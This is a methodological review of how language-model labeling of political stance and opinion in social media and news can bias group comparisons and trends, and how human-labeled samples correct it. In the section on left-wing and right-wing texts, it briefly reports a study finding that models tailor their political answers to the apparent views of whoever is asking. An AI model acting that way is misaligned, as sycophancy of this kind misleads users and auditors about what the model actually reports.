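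These results come from models that are now obsolete, but later tests have found related problems. Kotte had three small open models label 280 tweets about legalizing abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. The models overused the neutral label and labeled only 28% to 44% of the tweets as against, so even if all those labels were correct, they identified at most 41% to 65% of the opposing tweets. None of the four prompts tested fixed this, and adding language about safety and fairness lowered the share that one model labeled as against from 44% to 37%. Kotte suspects that training models to give socially acceptable answers contributes to the problem, but the three models differ in too many other ways to test that.

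*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared how GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and experts at AllSides, an organization that rates media bias, labeled news articles as left, center or right. Both models date from 2024 but are newer than those Li and colleagues used. Positive coverage of Trump made both the experts and the models more likely to label an article "right". Going from fairly negative to fairly positive coverage (the 25th to the 75th percentile) moved the experts' labels 0.14 of a category to the right, GPT-4o mini's 0.26 and Llama's 0.32. The experts' figure is imprecise, and Llama also produced the sentiment scores, so its own errors could inflate its result. Those errors can't explain GPT-4o mini's result, which suggests that it also relied more on tone than the experts did.

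### Left-wing and right-wing texts

Many language models give left-leaning answers to political questions, but those answers are poor evidence that the models mislabel what conservatives say. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a political questionnaire to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 variations in wording and format. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, though the results shifted considerably with the instructions, language and answer format. The researchers then told the models to adopt various political roles while labeling hate speech. The assigned role affected the labels only modestly, and less than the model's size or the group under attack did.

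Models' answers to opinion-poll questions depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models' answers became less like those of Democrats when the prompt suggested a Republican questioner. Political bias may still affect how models label text. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) traced political bias from the training text of older models to their detection of hate speech and misinformation. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model misreads conservatives has to test the model's labels.

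Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted 1,319 politicians' names into the same 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models for the sentiment toward the person named. A sentence about someone who helped to solve a conflict is equally favorable whoever it names, but the models gave more positive labels to left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative ones to right-wing and far-right politicians. The bias was stronger in larger models of the same family, so moving to a larger model may not help. Replacing the real names with plausible fictional ones made the labels more consistent and usually slightly more accurate.

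If the same bias applies to posts, a model would undercount praise for far-right politicians and might overcount criticism of them, so it would underestimate support among their followers. This bias isn't evidence that the model misreads right-wing people on other subjects.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, may have a similar gap. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used it to label the stance of news texts toward each American party. Its labels matched human labels 92% of the time for stance toward Democrats and 82% for stance toward Republicans. The comparison covered only 25 articles and 75 summaries of them, so chance could explain much of the gap. The accuracy figures also don't show which way the errors went.

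### Languages and countries

Political bias also varies with language. Elbouanani and colleagues found more of it in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Someone who tested a model only in English could therefore overestimate its bias in other languages, but models are often more accurate overall in English.

Models have more difficulty with low-resource languages, which have less text available for training. *DimStance* (2026) asked models to rate numerically how positive and how emotionally intense each stance was in English, German, Chinese, Nigerian Pidgin and Swahili texts, and reports persistent difficulty with the low-resource languages. A researcher comparing English and Swahili posts from Kenya could mistake a model's errors in reading Swahili for weaker support among people posting in Swahili.

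Local politics can also skew errors toward one side. In *Read Between the Lines* (2025), models labeling Bangla news did well on articles that criticized the government but poorly on neutral ones, and they tended to label ambiguous articles as pro-government. If ambiguous reporting became more common, perhaps because journalists grew more cautious, the labels from such a model could show growing support for the government even if support had not changed.

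### Whose labels count as correct

An equal opportunity difference compares a model's labels with reference labels from human coders, who may misread some groups too. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 coders and found widespread biases that depended on both the coder's background and the group that a post attacked. If coders and a model misread group B in the same way, the equal opportunity difference will be zero despite their errors.

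The choice of coders doesn't always matter much. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of coders from different demographic groups on three datasets, and none of 21 tests found a significant difference in error after correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, the largest gap was sizable, as the model disagreed with 38% of Black coders' labels on one dataset and 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups.

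Some studies can't show whether a model's errors differ between groups. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tracks stance toward the Israel-Gaza war on Reddit, one trained coder supplied all the reference labels, and the language model matched 87% of them. The paper warns that cultural bias may affect groups differently, but with only one coder, there is no way to tell whether a difference in accuracy between the two sides comes from the model or the coder.

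A better check would use several coders, including people familiar with how each group writes, and would sample each group separately. Fifty supporting posts from each group would usually be enough to detect the gap between 0.90 and 0.70 in the opening example. Detecting a gap between 0.90 and 0.80 would take about 200 from each.

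## How changing language and changing models distort trends

A model's error rates can differ between two dates, just as they can between two groups of speakers. This is called *drift*. The texts may change, as people adopt new slang, slogans and jokes, or the model may change, when its provider updates it or a researcher replaces it. Either change could make a share that stayed at 40% appear to rise to 43%, but the two need different checks.

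To check whether a model has changed, a researcher can have it relabel a fixed set of old texts and compare the new labels with the saved ones. If many more labels differ than in an ordinary rerun, the model or its settings have changed. This check can't detect changes in language, because the old texts contain no new slang. To detect those, the researcher has to label recent texts by hand and see whether the model makes different mistakes on them than on earlier texts.

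### How quickly older classifiers went out of date

Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2021), in *Opinions are Made to be Changed*, measured the effect of changing language on an older kind of classifier. They collected tweets about gender equality and healthcare from 2014 to 2019 and inferred each tweet's stance from its hashtags, which they then deleted. They read 225 of the tweets and found that 11% had been labelled with the wrong stance. They trained a small neural network on one year's tweets and tested it on tweets from the same year and from each later year. The share of supporting tweets was the same in every year, so changes in opinion could not affect the scores. The table shows the average F1.

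| Years between training and test tweets | Gender equality | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| **1** | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| **2** | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| **3** | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| **4** | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **5** | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Over five years, the classifiers' F1 scores fell by 15% for gender equality and 18% for healthcare. These percentages understate the decline, because random guessing would score about 0.5. The healthcare classifier lost roughly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. More than half of the loss came in the first year. The one-year figure is an average over five pairs of years, while the five-year figure comes from a single pair, 2014 and 2019.

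Changes in vocabulary seem to explain much of the loss. The further apart two years were, the fewer words their tweets shared. Updating the classifier's word representations with newer tweets that had no stance labels reduced the five-year loss to 5% and 7%. In a larger study, *Building for Tomorrow* (Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga, 2022), accuracy fell less for book reviews than for social media, where language changes faster.

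These figures are out of date because the classifiers learned which words signal support from a single year of tweets, whereas a large language model has learned from many years of text and can follow a codebook. It may still misread new language, but there is no reason to expect the same 18% loss.

### Whether newer models lose accuracy

*Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (Steel and Ruths, 2026) checked a newer model's accuracy year by year. The two researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on existing stance datasets and used it to label posts by Canadian politicians and influencers from January 2022 to June 2026. One of the researchers also labeled a sample by hand. The model's F1 was 0.77 for 2022, 0.70 for 2023, 0.76 for 2024, 0.65 for 2025 and 0.76 for 2026, with no steady decline.

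Each score is based on only 58 to 84 labels, so chance could account for most of the variation between scores and could also hide a real decline of several points. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model gets worse every year. The kind of material made a larger difference. F1 was 0.78 on written text and 0.51 on transcripts of speech, though the sample had only 59 transcripts. If video made up a growing share of the posts, errors could increase even if people's vocabulary stayed the same.

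*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate speech detection, seems to show a much clearer decline in performance. It tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations between words, as with "gammon", which once meant only ham and became a political insult.

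But the share of hateful posts also fell, from about half in 2017 to about 30% in 2022, as implied by the scores of models that labeled almost nothing as hateful. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of the posts that a model flags, which lowers its precision and therefore its F1. The published scores imply that GPT-4o found about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, while its specificity, the share of non-hateful posts it labeled correctly, fell from about 0.70 to 0.64. If its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.64. Most of the decline therefore comes from the lower share of hateful posts, and the rest could be chance, since the scores suggest that the 2017 sample had only about 120 posts.

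Researchers looking for drift should compare sensitivity and specificity across dates, because F1 can fall when neither has changed. The yearly scores in the Canadian study have the same weakness.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested new words directly by comparing each of 341 Reddit sentences with a version in which a recent coinage replaced one word without changing the meaning. GPT-4o labeled the two versions differently in 9.4% of cases. An ordinary synonym might also have changed some of those labels, so 9.4% is probably an upper estimate of the effect of novelty. The effect on a trend would depend on whether the changes favored one label.

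### Events after the training cutoff

Even a model that doesn't change becomes outdated. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's *effective training cutoff* as the latest date represented in its training data. If asked who holds a public office, the model may name the person who held it at the cutoff. The cutoff can be well before the model's release, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. A researcher therefore can't always choose a single cutoff date and trust every label for data from before it.

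Missing knowledge can change a stance label. *Stance Detection* describes two tweets supporting Univision, a Spanish-language television network then in a dispute with Donald Trump. Human coders labeled one tweet "against" Trump and the other "neutral", apparently because only the first tweet's coders knew about the dispute. A model trained before the dispute would also lack this information.

Suppose 40% of posts oppose data centers, and a local councilor named Okafor then becomes famous for blocking one. If a quarter of the opposing posts now say only "I'm with Okafor", a model whose training data didn't include the name may label them neutral. Measured opposition would then fall from 40% to 30%, even though the share of posts opposing data centers hadn't changed.

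*Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) suggests that a model may also label tweets from before its training cutoff more accurately because it saw them in training. Its accuracy would then drop on newer tweets even if they contained no unfamiliar names.

A direct test would use the same codebook to compare one model's stance labels with human labels on texts written just before and just after its training cutoff. Nobody seems to have published one. *Hatevolution* comes close, but all its Reddit posts were written before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. It is therefore unknown how much the cutoff affects stance labels.

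Researchers can add a short, neutral explanation of a new name to the prompt. They should then relabel the earlier posts with the same prompt, since background text can itself pull labels toward one side. Old texts can be difficult too. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), models had more trouble with the older speeches. Over a long enough period, the same model's accuracy could improve and then decline.

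### What happens when a provider changes the model

When researchers use a hosted model, one that runs on a company's computers, they specify it by name. A *snapshot* name refers to one fixed version, while an *alias* refers to whichever version the company currently recommends. From May 2024, DeepSeek used the alias "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model. Researchers who used this alias throughout a study could have switched models without changing their code.

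Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer hosted models. All nine used dated or versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias referred to. Setting the temperature to zero reduces variation in one snapshot's answers but doesn't stop the company from substituting another snapshot.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted models by sending each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities of the first token in its reply. They detected 37 changes, or about 0.86 per hosted model per year. None were at OpenAI, and most were at companies that host open models. Researchers who choose an open model therefore can't be sure it will stay the same unless they run their own copy. However, the method can detect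 a single step of additional training, so some of the 37 changes may have been too small to affect labels.

The best-known evidence that updates change a model's answers is from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts. They also found that a single version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again, so a similar difference between two versions would not be evidence of an update.

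*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) tested actual annotation, repeating 14 social science labeling tasks with GPT-4 after six months, in November 2023. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points and F1 by 0.022, but neither change was significant. This is reassuring, though two versions of a model, like two prompts, can be equally accurate and still give different totals.

Two more recent cases are more worrying, though less closely related to measuring stance. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same alias. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a change even in a dated snapshot of GPT-4o used to evaluate AI agents. The effect under study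 averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the testing software could also produce exact zeros.

There is strong evidence that hosted models can change without notice, but very little on how much this shifts stance totals. Researchers may also have to switch models because a company retires the old one. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that an older model can be hard to recover even if researchers recorded the version and prompt.

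### Keeping the model fixed or relabeling the archive

The simplest way to prevent changes in the model is to download an open one and keep the copy. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends including an open model as a baseline, partly because commercial models can change in ways their version names don't show. Gyawali and colleagues used one open model for their whole decade of vaccine posts, so an update can't explain their trend, although changing language still could. A saved model also becomes more out of date as a project continues to collect posts.

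Another option is to use a large model once, to train a small classifier. For *Whose Side Are You On?*, GPT-4o mini labeled about 38,000 Reddit comments on the Israel-Gaza war. A small classifier was trained on these comments and about 5,000 unrelated ones, then labeled 2.7 million comments from October 2023 to May 2025. *Whose Side Are You On?* uses this design partly to apply one fixed rule at every date and avoid depending on a company's updates to its model.

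The small classifier was less accurate than GPT-4o mini, with an F1 of 0.79 against human labels compared with 0.88. It labeled 12.9% of pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian and 6.5% of pro-Palestinian comments as pro-Israel. If those error rates stayed constant, they would distort a comparison of the two sides, but the results would still show which side was growing relative to the other. The paper acknowledges that the rates may have shifted as the rhetoric changed. A small classifier is also trained on fewer ways of expressing a view than the large model used to train it, so new slogans may affect it more.

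Researchers can instead relabel every text, old and new, each time they adopt a better model. At the prices Haman reported for good low-cost models, labeling 2.7 million comments would cost a few hundred dollars. Every label then comes from the same model, which can recognize recent names. However, researchers must have kept the original texts, and previously published figures will change. A newer model might also apply recent meanings to old texts, such as reading "gammon" as an insult in an old post about food.

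For a finished collection of texts, the best choice is probably to relabel everything with one recent model and save a copy of that model if it is open. If measurement is continuing, a fixed model can produce the regular figures, and periodically relabeling the texts with a newer model shows whether it finds the same trend.

None of these approaches guarantees constant error rates, so the human labels used to check them should come from the whole period. For *Who Shapes Brazil's Vaccine Debate?* (2026), coders labeled 50 randomly chosen YouTube comments from every month between 2018 and 2024. The resulting 600 comments a year are enough to check the error rates for each year, but not for each month.

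### Running the old and new models together

If a researcher has to replace a model partway through a study, both models can label the same texts during an *overlap period*. For example, they might both label 1,000 posts.

| | New model: support | New model: not support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model: support** | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| **Old model: not support** | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| **Total** | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

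The models disagree on 90 posts, or 9%. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language model systems, uses the same kind of percentage to measure drift between versions and to guide which cases to inspect. A trend depends more on the net difference, here three percentage points. Without the overlap, a researcher who switched models between two surveys would have reported a three-point rise in support.

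The table doesn't show which model is more accurate. The new one may detect hints of support that the old one missed, or it may misclassify complaints about protesters as support. People can find out by labeling the 90 posts on which the models disagree. Because there are only two possible labels, exactly one model will match the human label on each of these posts. If the new model matches on 60, it makes 30 fewer errors than the old one. But both models could still be wrong about many of the 910 posts on which they agree.

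Subtracting three points from every later estimate would be risky, because the difference between the models depends on the posts. If people hint at their support more often after the overlap, the gap will grow. The overlap should therefore include texts from several periods, especially ones with unusual events or slang. Running the old model twice also helps show how much of the 9% is ordinary variation between runs.

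Hosted models can be updated without warning, so researchers need to save a fixed set of texts and labels in advance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that organizations test a hosted model's updates before relying on them, much as programmers test a new version of a software library. Researchers studying opinion could use the model to relabel the same few hundred posts every month and check how many labels changed and in which direction.

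### Drift in human coders

Human coders' judgments also drift over time. Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, describe fatigue and gradual changes in interpretation as familiar problems, which researchers manage through discussion and repeated checks of agreement. For example, after reading hundreds of furious posts, a coder may start labeling as "neutral" mild complaints that they would have labeled "against" in the first week.

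If coders label fewer posts as opposition as they tire, reading the posts in date order would make opposition appear to fall. A model checked against their labels would then appear to have started overcounting opposition. Shuffling posts from all dates keeps fatigue from affecting later posts more than earlier ones. Researchers can also mix in posts that a coder has already labeled and check whether the labels change.

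A project that runs for years can't shuffle all its posts before labeling begins, because new ones keep arriving. Its coders can relabel some old posts alongside each new batch, so researchers can check whether the coders' standards have changed. New coders may also lack knowledge that earlier ones had. Someone labeling the Univision tweets today may never have heard of the dispute with Trump, and would need each tweet's date and a short note about the news at the time.

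## How often conclusions are wrong, and what human labels can correct

Labeling errors matter most when they change a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by repeating 37 labeling tasks from published social science datasets. The tasks included labeling stance on climate change, the ideology of British party manifestos and open-ended answers from the British Election Study. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, using at least five prompts per task.

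Baumann and colleagues then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For each test, they split the texts into two groups, by a keyword or by something known about the text or its author, and checked whether a label was more common in one group. For example, they could test whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. A comparison of posts from two dates has the same form. The researchers answered each question with human labels and again with each model's labels, and treated the human answer as correct.

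### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

Suppose a researcher compares posts from before and after a campaign. A *false positive* is a significant change in the model's labels where the human labels show none. A *miss* is a significant change in the human labels that the model's labels don't show. A *reversed sign* is a significant change in both sets of labels, but in opposite directions. The model's labels can also show a change in the right direction but of the wrong size. Baumann and colleagues call these effects exaggerated, but their measure also counts effects that are too small. The table shows the rates for the best and worst of the 18 models.

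| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| **False positives, where human labels show no difference** | 26% | 26% |
| **Misses, where human labels show a difference** | 32% | 59% |
| **Reversed signs, where human labels show a difference** | 4% | 16% |
| **Average error in the size of correctly detected effects** | 41% | 77% |
| **Wrong conclusions overall** | 31% | 50% |

The overall figure doesn't count errors in the estimated size of a difference. For GPT-4o, it is the average of the error rate when no difference exists (26%) and the rate when one does (36%, the misses plus the reversals), so it assumes that half of the differences researchers test for don't exist. Labels assigned at random led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time, mostly because they hid real differences.

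Some of the wrong conclusions in the 31% reflect only small differences between the human and model results. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If this probability is 4.9% with human labels and 5.1% with the model's, the model's conclusion counts as wrong even though the two estimates are almost the same. When the human result fell just short of significance, the false positive rate approached 70%. But errors were also common far from the threshold, and the overall error rate changed little when Baumann and colleagues allowed for chance in the human results.

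The study may also overstate how well the models would do in practice, because the researchers dropped texts on which human coders disagreed, and these probably included many of the hardest ones. Dropping them also weakens the finding that human agreement doesn't predict how often a model's labels mislead, because it left perfect agreement on most tasks that had several coders.

The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models on ideology. All 18 models are now old, and current ones probably lead to fewer wrong conclusions. But the gains from size were already shrinking. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters cut the Llama models' risk by 14 percentage points, while going from 8 to 70 billion cut it by only 5.

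### Why prompts matter little on average but a lot in one study

When Baumann and colleagues analyzed what predicts a wrong conclusion, the type of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain. This seems to conflict with their finding that someone free to choose among the models and prompts could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, hide 98% of the real differences and reverse 68% of them.

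The small figure describes whether one type of prompt, such as one with labeled examples or more detail, is better on average. The large figures describe whether at least one combination of model and prompt gives a particular wrong answer to a particular question. Suppose two prompts each lead to a wrong conclusion on 30 of 100 hypotheses, and 10 of those hypotheses are the same for both. The prompts are equally good, so the choice between them doesn't change the average risk. But someone who sees both results and reports the wrong one whenever possible can be wrong on 50 hypotheses. With more prompts, that person has more results to choose from, even if all the prompts are equally good.

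The analysis also held accuracy constant, so if a clearer prompt led to fewer wrong conclusions by making the labels more accurate, the analysis attributed that benefit to accuracy rather than to the prompt. In total, it explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong.

The 94% figure comes from at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, including models with 1 billion parameters, whose use a reviewer might question. With only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 70% of hypotheses and misses for 68%. These rates come from varying both the model and the prompt, so they don't show how often someone could reach a wrong conclusion by paraphrasing the prompt alone.

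A researcher who tries several prompts and stops when the result looks sensible is choosing a prompt by its result, even without intending to. Some choice of model and prompt also gave the right conclusion in 99% of cases without a real difference and 96% of cases with one, so a reader who sees the result from only one model and prompt can't tell whether that choice led to a right or wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

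### Why high accuracy does not protect an estimate

In one of the tasks, a model's labels had an F1 of 0.93, yet half of the conclusions drawn from them were wrong. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, explain how this can happen. Score each text 1 if it supports a policy and 0 if it doesn't, and define the model's error as its score minus the correct one. The average error is then the measured share minus the true share. For a comparison of two dates:

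measured change = true change + (average error at the second date − average error at the first)

If a researcher regresses the labels on a variable, the bias in the result equals what a regression of the labels' *errors* on that variable would give. For changes in opinion over time, the variable is the date, but it could also be the author's party or whether someone saw a persuasive message. The result is biased if the errors are related to the variable, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

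Suppose 400 of 1,000 posts support a policy at both dates. One model is 95% accurate, but its 50 errors at the first date are all missed supporters, and its 50 errors at the second are all opponents counted as supporters. The measured share rises from 35% to 45%. Another model is only 80% accurate but makes 100 errors in each direction at both dates, so the measured share is correctly 40% both times. Camuffo and colleagues warn that a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias". At that accuracy, the bias in a change between two shares can't exceed ten points, as in this example, but few real changes in opinion are that large.

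Ludwig and colleagues tested the problem on 10,000 bills from the US Congress. Human coders, trained for an academic quarter, had already labeled each bill's policy topic. The researchers had four GPT models label the bills too, using various prompts, and estimated how the topics related to facts such as the sponsor's party. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 5,000 bills and checked whether the 95% confidence interval from the model's labels contained the estimate from the human labels for all 10,000 bills, as it should about 95% of the time.

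For GPT-4o, the median rate across analyses and prompts was 92%, but in the worst 5% of cases it was 64% or lower. GPT-5-nano, a newer but smaller model, had a median of 78%, and 39% or lower in the worst 5%. The labels often gave a good answer, but it was impossible to tell from the labels alone when they didn't.

### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

If people label some of the texts that the model labeled, researchers can estimate the model's average error and remove it. Many researchers don't check at all, and Baumann and colleagues found that 48 of 85 papers recommending language models for labeling disregarded validation.

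The simplest correction starts with the model labeling every text. The researcher then draws a random sample, has people label it without seeing the model's answers, and adds the average difference to the model's estimate:

corrected share = model's share for all texts + (human share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

In the earlier example, support stays at 40%, but measured support rises to 43% because the model's specificity falls. The table shows what a random sample of 500 posts from each date would give on average for this example.

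| | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's share, all posts** | 40% | 43% |
| **Model's share, sampled posts** | 40% | 43% |
| **Human share, sampled posts** | 40% | 40% |
| **Human minus model** | 0 points | −3 points |
| **Corrected share** | 40% | 40% |

The correction removes the false rise even if the researcher doesn't know that specificity caused it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general version of this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. For a simple share, the general version gives the formula above.

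In the simulations with bills, Ludwig and colleagues applied the same idea to regressions. They used human labels for 250 of the 5,000 bills to estimate the bias in each result, then subtracted it. The confidence intervals then contained the right answer about 93% of the time in the median case for every model, and at least 90% of the time in nearly all cases. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

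The correction also reduces how much researchers can change the result by choosing among prompts. Two prompts can give different uncorrected estimates however many texts the model labels, but after correction both estimate the share that the human coders would have reported. The corrected estimates can still differ by chance, so a researcher could pick the one they prefer, but the differences shrink as the human sample grows.

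### How many human labels a trend needs

A real sample of 500 posts will rarely match the averages in the table. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for prediction-powered inference. If the model labels so many posts that chance barely affects its own share, then with *m* human labels at each date:

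standard error of the corrected change = √((v₁ + v₂) / m)

Here *v* is the variance of the human-minus-model difference at each date, which equals the model's error rate minus the square of its average error. At the first date the model mislabels 12% of posts and its average error is zero, so v₁ is 0.12. At the second date it mislabels 15% and its average error is three points, so v₂ is 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.149. With 500 labels per date, the standard error is √((0.12 + 0.149) / 500) = 0.023, or 2.3 points.

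Using the human labels alone would give 3.1 points. Their variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 at each date, because the labels have to measure the share of posts that are supportive. With the correction, they only have to measure how often and in which direction the model is wrong, which varies less because the model is right about most posts.

The table compares four ways to estimate the change in this example. One inverts the earlier measured-share formula, using sensitivity and specificity estimated from the human sample. Another is a tuned version of prediction-powered inference that gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative.

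| | Standard error with 500 labels per date | Labels per date for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels alone** | 3.1 points | 4,800 |
| **Inverting the measured-share formula** | 3.0 points | about 4,500 |
| **Adding the average difference** | 2.3 points | about 2,700 |
| **Adding a tuned difference** | 2.1 points | about 2,300 |

Inverting the formula barely improves on human labels alone, because dividing by the multiplier (0.75 at the first date and 0.70 at the second) magnifies chance errors in the sample. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples.

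Even the better methods need a lot of human labels. With 500 labels per date, the 95% confidence interval for the simple correction extends about 4.5 points on either side of the estimate. The correction removes the false three-point rise on average, but a real three-point rise would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,350 labels per date.

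The simple correction can also be worse than using the human labels alone. This happens when the difference between the human and model labels varies more than the human labels do. If the model's errors cancel out, this happens when it mislabels more than 24% of posts where 40% are supportive, or more than about 5% where only 5% are supportive. A researcher tracking a rare opinion should therefore use the tuned version or a very accurate model.

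### Correcting regressions and other analyses

Researchers often want more than a share, such as the relationship between stance and age after allowing for education. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced *design-based supervised learning*, which corrects the individual labels so that researchers can use them in many kinds of analysis. In simplified form, texts outside the human sample keep the model's label, and each sampled text gets:

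adjusted label = model's label + (human label − model's label) / probability of being sampled

Suppose people label 500 posts chosen at random from 10,000, so each post has a 5% chance of selection. If the model wrongly labeled a sampled post as support, the post's adjusted label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19. If the model missed a supporting post, the adjusted label is 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.05 = 20. These values fall far outside the range of 0 to 1 because each sampled error stands in for 20 errors in the whole collection. At the second date in the example, the model labels 4,300 posts as support, and an average sample contains 45 false positives and 30 misses. The adjusted labels add up to 4,300 − 45 × 20 + 30 × 20 = 4,000, or 40% of the posts, which is the correct share.

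The full method uses the sampled texts to predict the label a person would give, and puts that prediction in this formula in place of the model's label. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Egami and colleagues report low bias and roughly correct confidence intervals on 18 social science tasks.

### What the correction requires

The guarantee depends on random sampling with known probabilities. If coders check only the posts that a model finds difficult, they will find errors more often than they would in the whole collection, and applying the average difference to every post will overcorrect. Researchers can still check difficult posts more often if they record each post's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić et al., 2024) does this with *confidence-driven inference*, which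 uses the model's stated confidence to help choose texts for people to label. But every post needs some chance of selection, or coders will miss the errors that the model makes confidently.

Measuring a trend also requires new human labels in every period. Reusing the first date's average difference of zero at the second date would leave the false 43% in place. Egami and colleagues designed their method for collections of texts that are complete from the outset, and they list a change in the population of texts as a limitation.

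Each group that a study compares also needs its own sample of human labels. In the earlier example, groups A and B both supported a policy at 50%, but the model measured 50% in A and 40% in B. If each group writes half of the posts, the model's estimate for all posts is five points too low. Adding five points to both groups corrects the total but puts A at 55% and B at 45%, so the false gap remains. Comparing how much two groups changed requires four samples, one for each group in each period. With 500 labels in each sample and error rates like those in the trend example, the standard error of that comparison is about 3.3 points.

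The human labels must also be accurate, because the correction moves the estimate toward the coders' labels and can't remove an error they share with the model. Even accurate labels can't show that supporters have started posting more often.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested what happens when coders make mistakes. In one test, they used about 116,000 Wikipedia discussion comments that crowd workers had labeled for personal attacks, and estimated how attacks related to whether the writer was logged in. They treated the combined judgment of a separate group of workers as the truth, which gave a coefficient of −1.42. The estimate from the classifier's labels alone had a bias of 0.39. Correcting those labels with the majority label from two noisy coders reduced the bias only to 0.33, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained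 the true coefficient. In a simulation, majority votes also failed because both coders tended to err on the same difficult texts.

Chew and Williams propose a two-step correction. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert or panel gives a final label to a random part of it. Researchers use the final labels to correct the coders' labels, then use the coders' corrected labels to correct the model's. They can send the expert more of the items on which coders disagree, but they must also send some on which coders agree, because two coders can make the same mistake. In the Wikipedia test, this method nearly eliminated the bias. When the coders' labels were informative, it was also 10% to 17% more accurate than using the expert's labels alone. However, it assumes that the final labels are right.

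### The loss of power

Corrections make false positives rarer but can hide real changes. Baumann and colleagues compared several ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. When they replaced some of the model's labels with human ones and made no other correction, false positives occurred in 30% to 38% of cases. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the rate of misses and reversed signs rose by as much as 60 percentage points.

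Much of this lost power was illusory, because the uncorrected analysis detects more real changes partly by finding so many changes significant, whether or not they are real. If a model labels 100,000 posts at each date and the researcher treats the labels as correct, the standard error of the change is only about 0.2 points. A three-point change then looks certain whether it comes from opinion or from a fall in the model's specificity. A correction based on 500 human labels per date has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a three-point change from either source will usually not be significant.

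Human labels alone did better than the corrections, which is harder to explain. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%. With 1,000, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, fewer on average than with any method that used a model. But Ludwig and colleagues found that, for the bills, the corrected estimates were always more accurate than estimates from the human sample alone.

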